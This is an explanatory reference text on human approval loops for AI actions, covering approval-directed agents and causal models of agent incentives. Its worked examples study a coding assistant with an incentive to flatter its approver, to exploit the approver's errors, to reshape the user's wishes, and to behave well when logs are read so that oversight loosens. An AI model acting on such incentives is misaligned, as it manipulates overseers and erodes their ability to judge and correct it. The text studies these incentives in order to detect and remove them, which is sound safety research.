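# Who is the agent when a human approves an AI's actions? Causal tests of agency and incentives

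## Approval loops and the question of who is the agent

In an approval loop, a human's approval determines which of an AI system's actions go ahead, or which of them training reinforces. Programmers who use coding assistants work in one every day. For example, a programmer asks the assistant to make a slow test suite run faster. The assistant reads the code and proposes a plan, such as rewriting the four slowest tests. If the programmer approves the plan, the assistant carries it out. In this section, the proposer is the AI that suggests an action, and the approver is the human who judges it.

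Suppose the plan runs and the tests are now fast. This result seems to serve the programmer's purposes, since nothing ran without their consent, but it may also serve the assistant's. The assistant chose this plan from many it could have proposed, and if its training rewarded plans that people approve, it may have chosen this one because the programmer was likely to say yes. One could also say that the two act together as a single agent. We need to know whose aims steer the loop to predict what it will do in new circumstances and to judge whether the AI has a reason to manipulate the person.

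How much the approver contributes varies considerably, even within one product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most single commands are harmless, so the 97% by itself is weak evidence of how carefully users check them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the command in one permission request with a plainly dangerous one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them laxer than they would be at work, but that does not explain the decline.

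### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In the 2010s the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building AI systems around approval from the start. His essay *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A companion essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines V(a) as the extent to which the operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action, and the agent picks the a that maximises V(a). A goal-directed agent instead has a utility function U over outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. In chess, a goal-directed agent would make the moves it expects to help it win, while Arthur would make the moves it expects Hugh to rate highest.

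Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of each decision. Christiano's main argument for such a helper is that Hugh never has to do the rating. The procedure only asks what he would say, so he can oversee many Arthurs while doing something else, and the imagined Hugh can have days to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. The imagined Hugh can also judge very small steps, and the limit on each one need not apply to their combined result. For example, if he rates which branch of a chess game to explore next instead of the final move, billions of such ratings could add up to a player far stronger than he is. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer for Arthur's successor. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits Christiano and Ajeya Cotra with a method of this general kind, which arranges approval-directed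 agents in a hierarchy to make the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

Overseers also need less knowledge to rate an action than to rate a whole future. In Christiano's example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To steer the AI well, the overseer only needs to work out which box is the better bet given what the AI knows, not which box holds the diamond.

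Christiano claims two further advantages. The first is that the design locks in very little. An agent with a mistaken utility function may never correct the mistake, since by its own standard there is nothing to correct. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of, which can include changing Arthur's own reasoning or choosing a new overseer. The second is that approval-direction fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly and somebody soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. This argument is convincing for careless ratings, but weaker where Hugh consistently gives high marks to something that merely looks good. Christiano allows for one such case, in which Hugh approves of the actions that conceal the error.

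How cautiously Arthur acts depends on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh either penalise risky behaviour itself or make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur waits because waiting now rates higher. Arthur follows the same procedure in both cases, and only Hugh's ratings change.

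### Is "maximise approval" a goal?

The standard objection is that Arthur does have a goal, which is Hugh's approval. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that an agent is intuitively goal-directed if it searches over actions for the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. Arthur fits that description. Shah made an exception for agents that show goal-directed behaviour only because they are looking at some other agent, and a reader asked in what sense doing what another agent likes is not a goal. Shah largely conceded the point, dropping the label "not goal-directed" but keeping a narrower distinction between agents with their own goals and agents that pursue other agents' goals. That distinction seems right, and it is the one needed here, since an AI can be a powerful optimiser while the aims it serves come from the human.

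The objection also raises a practical problem that relabelling does not solve. A system that searches hard for high ratings will find actions that are rated highly by mistake. If Hugh would approve of a harmful action because he misunderstands it, a system that maximises his approval will take that action.

Christiano replies by applying approval-direction to Arthur's internal decisions as well. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly, not because it helps win approval for the final action. Hugh would rate looking for holes in his judgment poorly, so Arthur would not look for them. In the notation of *Abstract approval-direction*, each internal decision i has its own approval function Vᵢ, instead of serving the single V of the final output. Not every step can be chosen this way, because a computer has to move numbers between registers even to ask whether Hugh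 would approve of moving one. At the lowest level the machine just follows its program, and Christiano points out that the same is true of goal-directed machines.

How good is the reply? It removes the motive to exploit Hugh's errors only to the extent that Hugh's ratings of the internal steps are sound, and there are vastly more of those steps, most of them harder for a person to understand. Christiano concedes that if the heuristics standing in for the Vᵢ are too crude, the system may in effect go back to optimising V. Of the three concerns listed at the end of *Approval directed agents*, the one Christiano ranks as probably most important is whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. His guess was that this depends on how AI develops. The companion essay adds another difficulty, for systems that learn from real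 ratings: a sufficiently optimised action might distort a person's judgment merely by being shown to them. Some researchers, Christiano notes, regard that as fatal. (Other designs try to have the human judge a plan before it can influence them.)

### Gates, later ratings and predicted ratings

The programmer with the coding assistant and Hugh on the beach both "approve", but they stand in quite different places relative to the action.

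The action waits until the programmer answers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines this role causally. A human is "in the loop" of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. The paper distinguishes this from a veto window, in which the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. There the human is a switch, able to redirect a process that runs by default. The human's causal role is different in kind in the two arrangements, although an old scale of automation levels places the veto window just one level higher.

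*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends placing human decisions at defined points, according to how risky and how reversible the action is, and relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

A person can also rate an action after the AI has chosen it. The rating then comes too late to stop the action but affects later behaviour, usually through training. Baum and Laux make the same point about periodic review, which changes the process but not the individual decision. The rating may still come before the action's consequences. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method in which an overseer rates each step by how useful it looks for the future and must not draw on how things actually turned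 out.

Arthur can act without a human present, because the system chooses actions using a model of how Hugh would rate them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing live human approval in its coding agent with a similar mechanism, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The check is the default on most plans. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Unlike Arthur's model, it looks for danger and for a mismatch with the user's intent, and does not predict what this particular user would say. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the human.

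The three arrangements differ in how soon a change in the approver's opinion affects the system's actions. With a live gate, which requires approval before each action, the new opinion affects the next action. With later ratings, the new opinion has no effect until further training. With predicted ratings, the system keeps acting on the old opinion until someone updates the model of the approver.

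### The loop as a causal model

To say anything more exact about who steers whom, researchers in this area use causal models. The basic object is a structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes plus some random noise. Here is one for the programmer's loop, with invented numbers. The assistant proposes either to rewrite the slow tests or to delete them, with equal probability. The programmer always approves a rewrite. They approve a deletion only when they are skimming, which happens 20% of the time. If they approve, the plan runs, and otherwise nothing changes. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another:

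```
Plan → Approval → Result
Plan → Result
```

In this model, the programmer approves all of the rewrites (50% of proposals) and a fifth of the deletions (10%), or 60% of proposals in total. One in six approved plans is therefore a deletion.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and ignores its usual causes. Suppose the programmer ticks "don't ask again", so that every plan gets a yes. The notation is do(Approval = yes), and the arrow into Approval disappears:

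```
Plan → Result ← Approval = yes
```

Now half of the plans that run are deletions. An observed approval gives information about the plan because it came from the programmer's judgment, while a forced approval gives none. Distinguishing the two requires a causal model, and most questions about approval loops depend on interventions like forcing an approval.

So far nobody in the model is trying to do anything. To represent aims, one sorts the variables into three types. A decision node is a variable that some decision-maker gets to choose. A utility node is what that decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. The rest are chance nodes, which simply follow their causes. With one decision-maker the labelled graph is a causal influence diagram, and with several it is a game graph. The trouble is that the programmer's loop accepts more than one labelling. The assistant may be the decision-maker,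 with approval as its utility:

```
Plan (decision) → Approval (utility)
```

Or the programmer may be, with the plan as a chance event that they observe before choosing:

```
Plan (chance) → Approval (decision) → Result (chance) → Benefit (utility)
Plan (chance) → Result (chance)
```

A decision node has no fixed equation. The decision-maker supplies one, a decision rule, which maps what they observe to what they do. For the programmer it is a function π from plans to answers:

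```
Plan → Approval = π(Plan) → Result → Benefit
```

Say a rewrite is worth 1 to the programmer, a deletion costs 4 because bugs will slip through, and no change is worth 0. The expected benefit of some possible rules is then:

| Decision rule | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | −1.5 |
| Reject everything | 0 |
| Approve rewrites, and deletions one time in five | 0.1 |
| Approve rewrites only | 0.5 |

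The skimming programmer in the first model follows the rule worth 0.1. Once a rule is fixed, the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model again, and we can calculate with it as before.

### A working sense of "source of agency"

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often just assume which labelling is correct, and that a wrong choice can spoil the safety analysis built on it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collaboration, list three basic features of an agent: it has options, its behaviour has consequences, and it does things because of those consequences. The first two do not distinguish the proposer from the approver, since both have options and both affect the result. The power to block a plan does not settle the question either. A programmer who approves everything without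 reading it is still "in the loop" as Baum and Laux define it, because no plan runs without their approval.

Shah's essay illustrates the third feature with two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One works out each move from the rules, and the other looks its moves up in a table. Their games are indistinguishable until the rules change so that three in a row loses. After that, the first program still plays well and the second plays terribly, because only the first chooses its moves for what they lead to. Kenton and colleagues base a formal test for agents on this kind of adaptation.

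In an approval loop, one party may adapt to a change and the other may then adapt to the first. This reference uses "source of agency", which is not a standard term, for the part of the loop where the adaptation starts. Its decision rule responds directly to what actions lead to, while the other parts respond only through it. Suppose a second test suite now catches the same bugs, so deleting the slow tests does no harm. If the programmer learns of this and starts to approve deletions, and the assistant proposes more of them only because they now get approved, the programmer is the source. If the assistant proposes more deletions just because it learns of the second suite, while the programmer's habits stay the same, the assistant is responding directly. Both may respond directly, in which case the loop has no single source.

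The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as relative to that choice. A man whose sprinkler has broken has no agency in a model of the sprinkler and lawn, though he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, an assistant whose training has ended may not respond to the second test suite in a model of one afternoon's work, but it may well respond in a model that also covers its next round of training.

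## What the AI gains by influencing its approver

The simplest causal influence diagram of an approval loop has one decision-maker, the AI, and treats the human as part of the AI's environment. This diagram lets us say precisely what the AI would gain by influencing the person who approves its proposals. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four concepts for doing so. Value of information and the response incentive concern what an AI has reason to learn or react to, while value of control and the instrumental control incentive concern what it has reason to change. Decision analysts had long used such diagrams to help people make better decisions, but *Agent Incentives* uses them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at maximising a given objective.

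### A loop with one decision-maker

This example returns to the programmer and the coding assistant, with new invented numbers. The programmer is equally likely to want a small patch or a full rewrite, and their request makes clear which. The assistant chooses what to propose and how to present it. A candid presentation only describes the plan, while a flattering one also praises the programmer's code. The programmer is either attentive or relaxed when reviewing the plan. They are relaxed 25% of the time after a candid presentation and 75% of the time after a flattering one.

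A relaxed programmer approves the kind of plan they wanted with probability 0.9, while an attentive programmer approves it with probability 0.5, since plans often have flaws. If the plan is not the kind they wanted, these probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The assistant's utility is 1 if it gets approval and 0 otherwise.

```
Wishes (chance) → Request (chance) → Proposal (decision)
Wishes → Approval (utility)
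Proposal → State of mind (chance) → Approval
Proposal → Approval
```

The direct arrow from Proposal to Approval is there because the programmer cares which plan they get. The presentation affects approval only through their state of mind. A candid presentation of the right plan wins approval with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a flattering one with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The four options compare as follows:

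| Plan | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| The kind the programmer wants | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The other kind | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best decision rule is therefore to propose what the request asks for and to flatter.

### What the AI has reason to learn and respond to

An observation is *material* if losing it would lower the highest expected utility any decision rule can reach. Without seeing the request, the assistant's best option is to pick a plan at random and flatter, which wins approval with probability 0.6. Seeing the request raises the highest achievable probability to 0.8, so the request is material and worth 0.2.

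*Value of information* extends the idea to variables the AI does not observe. Such a variable X has value of information if it would be material once an arrow was added from X to the decision, letting the AI see X before it acts. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle.

Often the graph alone shows that a variable X has no value of information. This is true if every path between X and the utility is blocked once we know the decision and everything the AI observes besides X. A path is blocked if we know a variable in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). It is also blocked where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), unless we know B or something that B affects. Request is connected to Approval through the fork Request ← Wishes → Approval, and this path is open because the assistant does not observe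 Wishes. If the assistant could read the programmer's wishes directly, the path would be blocked and the request would become useless to it.

Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one set of equations that fits its arrows produces the incentive. The loop's graph admits value of information for Wishes because an arrow runs directly from Wishes to Approval. With these numbers the value is zero, because the request already reveals the wish. It would be positive if requests were sometimes vague.

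A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal decision rule, some intervention on that variable would change what the AI does in some circumstances. The AI doesn't have to observe the variable itself. For example, if we intervene on Wishes so that a programmer who wanted a patch now wants a rewrite, the request changes and the assistant proposes a rewrite. The graphical criterion for a response incentive is met if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after we delete every arrow into the decision that comes from a useless observation. Here the path Wishes → Request → Proposal remains.

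A system can have a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information. Suppose a university admissions system predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the grade, and gender affects nothing. The system has a response incentive on race, although it never sees race, because every optimal predictor uses the school. But race has no value of information, because knowing it wouldn't improve a prediction that already uses the school.

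### What the AI has reason to change

A variable has positive *value of control* if the AI could get higher expected utility by also choosing the rule that sets it. If the assistant could always make the programmer relaxed, the right plan would win approval with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, so control over the programmer's state of mind is worth 0.1. The criterion is that a directed path leads from the variable to the utility after the useless observations are removed from the graph.

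Value of control is too broad a guide to behaviour because it ignores what the AI is able to do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not the program can cause this. Similarly, the loop's graph allows the programmer's wishes to have value of control, although no arrow leads to them from anything the assistant does.

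The *instrumental control incentive* adds the missing condition, that the AI's own decision can move the variable. Write X_d for the value that X would take if the AI made decision d, and U for its utility. Then U with X set to X_d is the utility that results when the AI's actual decision stands in every other respect but X comes out as it would have under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal decision rule, switching X in this way for some alternative d would change expected utility:

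```
E[U with X set to X_d | observations]  ≠  E[U | observations]
```

In the loop, let X be the programmer's state of mind and d a candid presentation of the same plan. The assistant still flatters, but the programmer is in the state that candour would have left them in:

```
actual state of mind:                0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8
state of mind as if after candour:   0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6
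```

The two differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the programmer's state of mind. The assistant would also lose 0.2 by actually switching to a candid presentation, which confirms that the whole advantage of flattery comes from its effect on that state of mind.

The graphical criterion is that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. To prove the "only if" direction, suppose no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, or X cannot affect the utility, so changing X makes no difference. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever the equations are.

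For the other half, suppose such a path exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the later variables copy that 0 and the utility is 0. So at least one model with this graph contains the incentive.

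This proof also shows that the incentive is impossible without such a path in the graph, but a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because the same graph would fit a programmer who is immune to praise. The criterion doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. It would give the same result if flattery raised approval only from 0.6 to 0.601.

Approval itself always satisfies the criterion, since any AI that can affect its utility has an incentive to do so. The problem is the incentive to influence what lies between the proposal and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues apply the criterion to MONA, their method of training on an overseer's step-by-step ratings. They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive on that step's state and rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the incentive also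 covers all later ones. MONA therefore removes the AI's reason to set up rewards many steps ahead, but not its reason to please the overseer now. If the overseer's mood lies between the action and its rating, the criterion applies to that mood too.

### Holding the state of mind fixed

The incentive to flatter disappears if the programmer's state of mind no longer depends on the presentation. In the graph this deletes the arrow from Proposal to State of mind, and with it the only path through that variable. Approval for the right plan then has these probabilities:

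| State of mind | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the presentation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always attentive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always relaxed | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The assistant still has an incentive to propose the right plan. An attentive programmer approves the right plan with probability 0.5 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, so the assistant's request matters as much as before.

Removing an assistant's incentive to influence a person's judgment does not make that judgment good. In the last row of the table, the programmer is always relaxed, so the assistant has nothing to gain from flattery, but the programmer also approves half of the plans they do not want.

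A company might have its programmers review plans in a standard form that leaves no room for praise. This blocks only the kinds of influence the designers thought of, and the content of a plan can still please the reviewer. Another approach, called a path-specific objective, leaves the reviewer just as open to influence but scores the AI as though they were not.

### Following a person's wishes without working on the person

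In this loop, the AI has a response incentive on the programmer's wishes and an instrumental control incentive on the programmer's state of mind. Most people would want it to have only the first. An assistant without the response incentive would have no reason to read the request. Everitt and colleagues give a shutdown button as an example of something an AI should have an incentive to respond to. They also note that the fear of an advanced AI manipulating its overseer to obtain reward is a fear of an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

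A designer can remove one incentive and keep the other, as fixing the state of mind does, because the two depend on different paths. This only works if the modeller splits the human into several variables. A causal influence diagram cannot contain a cycle, so a single node for "the human" could not both inform the proposal and be affected by it. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues draw a user's original and influenced opinions as separate nodes in their example of a system that recommends posts to win clicks. The system has an instrumental control incentive only on the influenced opinions.

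The division is harder to make when the AI can change what people want. Suppose that over several months the assistant persuades the programmer that rewrites are always better, and rewrites happen to be easier to get approved. By the end, it is faithfully following wishes that it has shaped. A graph of one session would contain only the desirable incentive, because the earlier influence lies outside it. A graph of all the months would include a path from early proposals through later wishes to later approvals, and the criterion would flag the wishes themselves.

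A response incentive is not always good either. In the admissions example, it means every optimal predictor treats some applicants differently because of their race. Whether an incentive is welcome depends on the variable, and people have to judge this because the formal definitions don't cover it.

### Incentives, intentions and side effects

An AI can have an instrumental control incentive without manipulating anyone. Suppose a filter detects flattery and deducts 0.3 from the assistant's score. Candour now scores 0.6 and flattery 0.5, so the assistant is candid. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because it would score 0.8 if it could be candid and have the programmer in the state that flattery produces. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies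 would gain or lose through control of a variable.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a test for intention. An agent intends to influence a variable if the option it turned down would have done just as well had the variable been guaranteed to come out as it did. Without the filter, the assistant turned down candour. Given the state of mind that flattery produces, candour would also have scored 0.8, so the assistant flattered the programmer because of the effect on the programmer's state of mind. With the filter, the assistant turned down flattery. Given the state of mind that candour produces, flattery would have scored only 0.3, compared with 0.6 for candour, so the programmer's state of mind is not why the assistant was candid. The graphical criterion for intention is the same as for the control incentive, so the graph cannot separate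 the two cases. Separating them requires numbers that describe what the agent believes, which may be wrong.

The control incentive also misses harm that doesn't serve the AI's objective. Suppose programmers who get a lot of praise gradually stop reading code closely, even in work the assistant has no part in. If the assistant's utility counts only today's approvals, no path leads from that habit to its utility, so there is no control incentive on the habit even though the habit changes. Carey's *impact incentive* covers such cases. It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable further than some threshold from where a baseline policy would leave it, and its criterion requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and the utility. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence people, which deliberately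 includes accidental side effects. The broader notion seems the safer default for protecting the approver, while the narrower one is better for finding out whether the AI's objective rewards the manipulation.

### The human as a chance node

In all of these results, the programmer is a chance node with a fixed equation. The programmer approves with probability 0.9 or 0.5 depending on their mood, and these probabilities stay the same however the assistant behaves. So an analysis that draws the AI as the only decision-maker assumes from the start that the AI is the only agent in the loop.

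Researchers do not always model the human as an agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams for many proposed ways of building safe AI. In the diagram for reward modelling, where an AI learns what to pursue from human feedback, the feedback comes from a fixed process that takes in past events and the person's preferences. The human's actions are decisions in the diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human who knows the goal works alongside an AI that has to infer it, and both maximise the same rewards. The paper justifies treating a system as an agent by the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that doing so is reasonable whenever it predicts the system's behaviour well. It also acknowledges that a modeller has some choice about which parts of a setup to treat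 as agents.

The arrows are also assumptions. The same paper models Christiano's act-based agents (another name for approval-directed agents) with the diagram for ordinary supervised learning, in which the AI's answer does not affect the label a human provides. Without an arrow from the answer to the human, the AI cannot have a control incentive on the human. Whether this diagram fits a given system depends on how the system gets its ratings. If a person looks at the AI's answer before rating it, the diagram should include that arrow.

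Carey gives an example in which whether there is an incentive depends on what one counts as the agent. A Q-learner learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose its action affects the next state of the world, which determines the reward. If the whole system is the agent and the reward is its utility, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state, because its action affects the reward through that state. But one could also take the agent to be just the small component that picks the highest estimate. Its utility is that estimate, which depends on the current situation and the action. The next state is then a side effect, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

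The two diagrams describe the same physical system. Carey notes that any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective in the second as in the first. The same ambiguity arises when a learned model replaces the approver. The safety argument "this system has no incentive to influence its overseer" is therefore only as strong as the reasons for where it draws the agent's boundaries.

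### When the approver decides too

The obvious remedy is to give the approver a decision and a utility of their own. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for this, called causal games. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of decision rules in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, so we might ask whether setting a variable to some value would raise a player's expected payoff in all of them.

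With two decision-makers, the effect of an intervention depends on whether they know about it before they settle on their rules. In a tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) ask how a learning agent behaves if someone changes its helper's policy to "always approve". In the coding loop, if the assistant does not know about this change, it goes on proposing the right plan with flattery. If it does know, all four of its options are certain to win approval, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. The unwelcome control incentive that led it to flatter disappears, but so does the welcome response incentive that led it to propose what the programmer asked for.

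Graphical analysis of strategic influence is older than causal games. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) presents an algorithm that searches a game graph for patterns such as manipulation and signalling. In an example with a principal and an agent who works for them, the algorithm finds that each can manipulate the other, and that the agent can signal what type of worker they are through their effort. More recent work has used causal games for other purposes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) computes equilibria and the effects of interventions in a game of military deterrence, and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes on the players' policies to steer a group of learning agents towards a desired outcome.

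The four incentive concepts have developed more slowly. Carey extends them to one agent that makes several decisions, where an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. In his example, a lock opens on 9-9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if the first is a 9, but if the first is an 8, the second makes no difference. If the single-decision criteria rule out an incentive when all the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, the incentive is absent under every version of the extended definition, though the converse does not hold. The extension covers an assistant that makes fifty proposals in a row, but not an approver with aims of their own.

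Carey left the full analysis of the case with several agents to future work, but his reasons for expecting different criteria there bear directly on approval loops. The first reason is that an equilibrium limits how the other party can behave, so some incentives that the single-agent criteria allow may be impossible. Suppose the programmer chooses how to respond to praise, and praise carries no information about the plan. In one equilibrium, the programmer ignores praise. The assistant then gains nothing by flattering the programmer, even though the presentation still reaches them and the graph is unchanged.

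His second reason points the other way. If another player can observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the two policies may affect each other through paths missing from the original graph. Suppose the programmer reads the logs of the assistant's overnight work, when nobody reviews its actions, and uses them to decide how strictly to check its proposals during the day. A graph of one daytime session has no path from the overnight work to the programmer's approval, so under the single-agent criterion the assistant has no incentive to influence approval that way. But the assistant can make daytime approval easier to get by behaving well at night.

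## A causal test for finding agents

The incentive criteria apply only once someone has decided which variables are decisions and who makes them. Kenton and colleagues propose to settle this by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its full set of decision rules) if its actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate the idea with a firm and a rock. Suppose the firm has ten potential customers for a product that costs 2 per unit to make. All ten would buy at a price of 5, and four would still buy at 8. The firm earns 30 at the lower price and 24 at the higher one, so it charges 5. If customers became less sensitive to price and six would pay 8, the firm would earn 36 at the higher price, and it would switch once it found out. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water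 would run past it.

The firm's price and the rock's size are both optimal as things stand, so optimal behaviour doesn't distinguish an agent from a lucky accident. The difference only shows when circumstances change, as with Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs. The definition therefore concerns circumstances that may never arise unless an experimenter creates them.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it headed for with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

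```
Direction (decision) → Position (chance) → Cheese (utility)
```

The mouse does best to head right:

```
head right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
head left:   0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3
```

Now let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it headed, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Changing these two numbers sometimes changes the best direction:

| p | q | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Best direction |
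|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

Heading right is best whenever p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it. Slightly more slippery ice doesn't change what the mouse should do. Its best choice changes only when the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

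### Giving each rule a variable of its own

The mouse's diagram has no place for a change in the ice, because p is part of the equation for Position and not a variable. A mechanised causal graph fixes this by adding a mechanism variable for every ordinary variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Kenton and colleagues adapted the idea from the causal games of Hammond and colleagues. In the mouse's world, the mechanism of Position is p, the mechanism of Cheese is q, and the mechanism of Direction is the mouse's decision rule:

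```
Direction → Position → Cheese

Mouse's rule → Direction
p → Position
q → Cheese

p → Mouse's rule
q → Mouse's rule
```

The last two arrows represent the mouse's adaptation. Causal modellers usually leave such arrows out because they assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. This is reasonable for physical laws. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country. But the assumption fails for the mouse, whose rule depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be.

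These two arrows also run against the order of events. The mouse chooses a direction before it reaches a position or finds any cheese, but the mechanisms of those later events still affect its choice. This is possible because the ice and the cheese follow the same pattern on every run, so the mouse can know the pattern before it sets off.

### Changes the system can learn about

An experimenter could interfere with the mouse in two ways. The first is to pick it up during a single run and put it on the left square. This intervenes on Position itself, and the mouse can't take it into account when it chooses. The second is to replace the ice for all future runs, which intervenes on p. The mouse then keeps ending up on the wrong side and eventually starts heading left.

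Only the second kind of intervention can reveal adaptation, and only if the system can find out about it. If the experimenter replaced the ice and then watched only one run, the mouse would go right as before, and the test would not distinguish it from the rock. Mice learn about such changes through repeated trials, while people can be told. Hammond and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all players know the parameters of the game.

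In a real experiment, this makes a negative result harder to interpret than a positive one. If the mouse's rule changes along with the ice, something has adapted. If the rule stays the same, the mouse may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed that the ice changed, and the experimenter needs separate evidence to tell which.

Repeated trials also explain where the arrows between mechanisms come from. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues consider a learner that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a payout. In a detailed graph of two rounds, the payout mechanism affects the first payout, which affects the learner's rule in the second round. If we leave the first round's lever and payout out of the graph, an arrow runs straight from the payout mechanism to the later rule. We can then merge the two rounds into a graph with one variable for the payout mechanism and one for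 the learner's rule. A single arrow from the mechanism to the rule summarises everything the learner picks up over many rounds. To measure the rule, we observe many rounds after the learning has settled.

### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows with a method they call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, sets W to two different values, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables. The mouse's world has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are thirty pairs to test.

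With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from p to the mouse's rule. With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so there is an arrow from q as well. Forcing the mouse to head left on every run changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows lead back from the mouse's rule. With q fixed at 0.5, the mouse's chance of cheese is 0.5 whichever way it heads and whatever p is, so changing p gives it no reason to switch. The experimenter must therefore try other values of q before concluding that an arrow is missing.

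Holding everything else fixed ensures each arrow represents a direct effect. It also lets the method handle cycles, which arise when two players' rules respond to each other.

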